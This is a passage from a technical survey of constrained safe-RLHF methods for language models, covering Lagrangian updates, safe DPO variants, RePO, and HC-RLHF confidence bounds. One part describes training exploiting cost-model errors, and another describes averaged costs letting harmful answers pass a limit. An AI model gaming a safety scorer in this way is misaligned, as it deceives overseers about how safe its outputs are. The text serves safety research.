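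The driving results were closer. A 3-billion-parameter model that takes images and text as input had to avoid collisions, stay within the drivable area and keep to the right direction in 99% of scenes. On real test scenes, separate normalisation scored 0.774 overall, compared with 0.743 for mixing first and 0.737 for PPO-Lagrangian. On synthetic scenes that required the car to recover from errors, PPO-Lagrangian scored higher, at 0.536 against 0.516. It also avoided collisions in more of the real scenes, 98.6% against 95.7%. No method met all three targets on the test scenes, which were harder than the training scenes.

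Other teams have adopted separate normalisation. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses it to train robot control models and limits a cost computed from the worst moments of each run. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies the method of Girgis and colleagues to language models that choose clinical actions, with one cost for safety and another for diagnostic spending. It reports the measured safety levels because the method does not guarantee that the limit holds.

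The multipliers in these methods can still oscillate. To stabilise the final model, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) adds optimistic steps to both updates, as Ding and colleagues did for constrained MDPs.

### Training directly on preferences

A different line of work drops the loop altogether. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, as *Suan* (2026) recounts. Without a cost, solving that formula for the reward gives

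$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a term that depends only on }x.$$

The last term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two answers to the same prompt. Supervised learning can therefore fit the policy to human preferences, with no reward model and no sampling during training. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) was an early attempt to add the Safe RLHF constraint to this framework.

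*BSO* (2026) describes two later methods. SACPO trains for helpfulness first and then for safety. The best policy for a fixed λ shows why this can work, since its exponential splits into two factors:

$$\pi_\lambda\;\propto\;\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}\big]\,e^{-\lambda C/\beta}.$$

The bracketed term is the policy trained for helpfulness alone. Using it as the reference for the second stage, with a KL weight of $\beta/\lambda$, gives the same result as training for helpfulness and safety at once. SafeDPO goes further and edits the preference data, reversing any pair in which people preferred a harmful answer to a safe one.

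These methods take less compute and cannot oscillate between updates of θ and λ, but they lose the feedback that a measured cost provides. SACPO requires choosing λ or searching for it. SafeDPO's reversal gives strict priority to safe answers without a numerical limit, so a designer cannot use it to specify an average cost of −3.

Other proposals keep the cost score but use it differently. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

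### Averages that hide harmful answers

A limit on average cost is a particular problem when costs can be negative, because very safe answers can offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two prompts whose answers cost −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 although one of its two answers is harmful. In one of the paper's experiments, the cost model scored nearly half of the starting model's answers as harmful, although the average cost was already within the limit, and training with that limit did not make the model safer.

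The RePO method replaces the cost $C$ with $\max\{C,0\}$. Safe answers then cannot offset harmful ones, so the average is zero only if no answer has a positive cost. In practice, safe answers in each batch receive only the reward update, and harmful ones receive the combined update. This reduced the number of harmful answers in the same experiment.

However, the average of $\max\{C,0\}$ cannot be below zero, so no policy can satisfy the new constraint with slack. Slater's condition therefore fails, and a finite optimal multiplier may not exist. A language model with a softmax output also gives every possible answer some probability, including harmful ones, so the constraint never holds exactly and the ordinary multiplier update can only raise λ. RePO therefore applies a growing penalty to harmful answers but does not guarantee that the model never produces them.

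Girgis and colleagues use a milder remedy, which is to make each cost 0 or 1. The limit is then the permitted rate of violations, and all safe answers count equally. But all violations also count equally, however severe, and a model that meets a 1% limit may still fail every time on 1% of prompts. A later method, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its mean.

### Confidence in a learned score

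The average is also only an estimate from a sample of prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a separate test. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts, trains on the rest with a stricter cost limit, and then scores the model's answers to the unused prompts. It returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the limit. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found". For $m$ test prompts, the bound is

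$$\bar C+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{\hat\sigma_C}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\bar C$ and $\hat\sigma_C$ are the mean and standard deviation of the test costs, δ is the permitted probability of error, and $t$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution. With 1,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and δ = 0.05, the average cost has to be about 0.26 below the limit. The guarantee is approximate because it assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed.

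This test rules out most lucky passes, but it certifies the same average as before, so a cost of −10 can still offset a cost of 5. Chittepu and colleagues also train their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used. The comparison loss does not fix the zero point of the cost, so a certified average below zero need not mean that a typical answer is safe.

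Even with a fixed zero point, the limit applies to the score that the cost model gives an answer. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 85.8% of test answers as safe or harmful. Training can exploit the remaining errors, because an answer wrongly scored as safe helps to meet the limit just as well as a safe one. This is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues describe, applied to cost. Retraining the cost model in each round on the latest language model's answers, as in Safe RLHF, corrects some of these errors after they appear.

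A held-out test could use human labels instead of the cost model. If people find no harmful answers to 300 randomly chosen test prompts, the true rate on such prompts is below 1% with 95% confidence. This bound would not apply to users who search for prompts that make the model fail.
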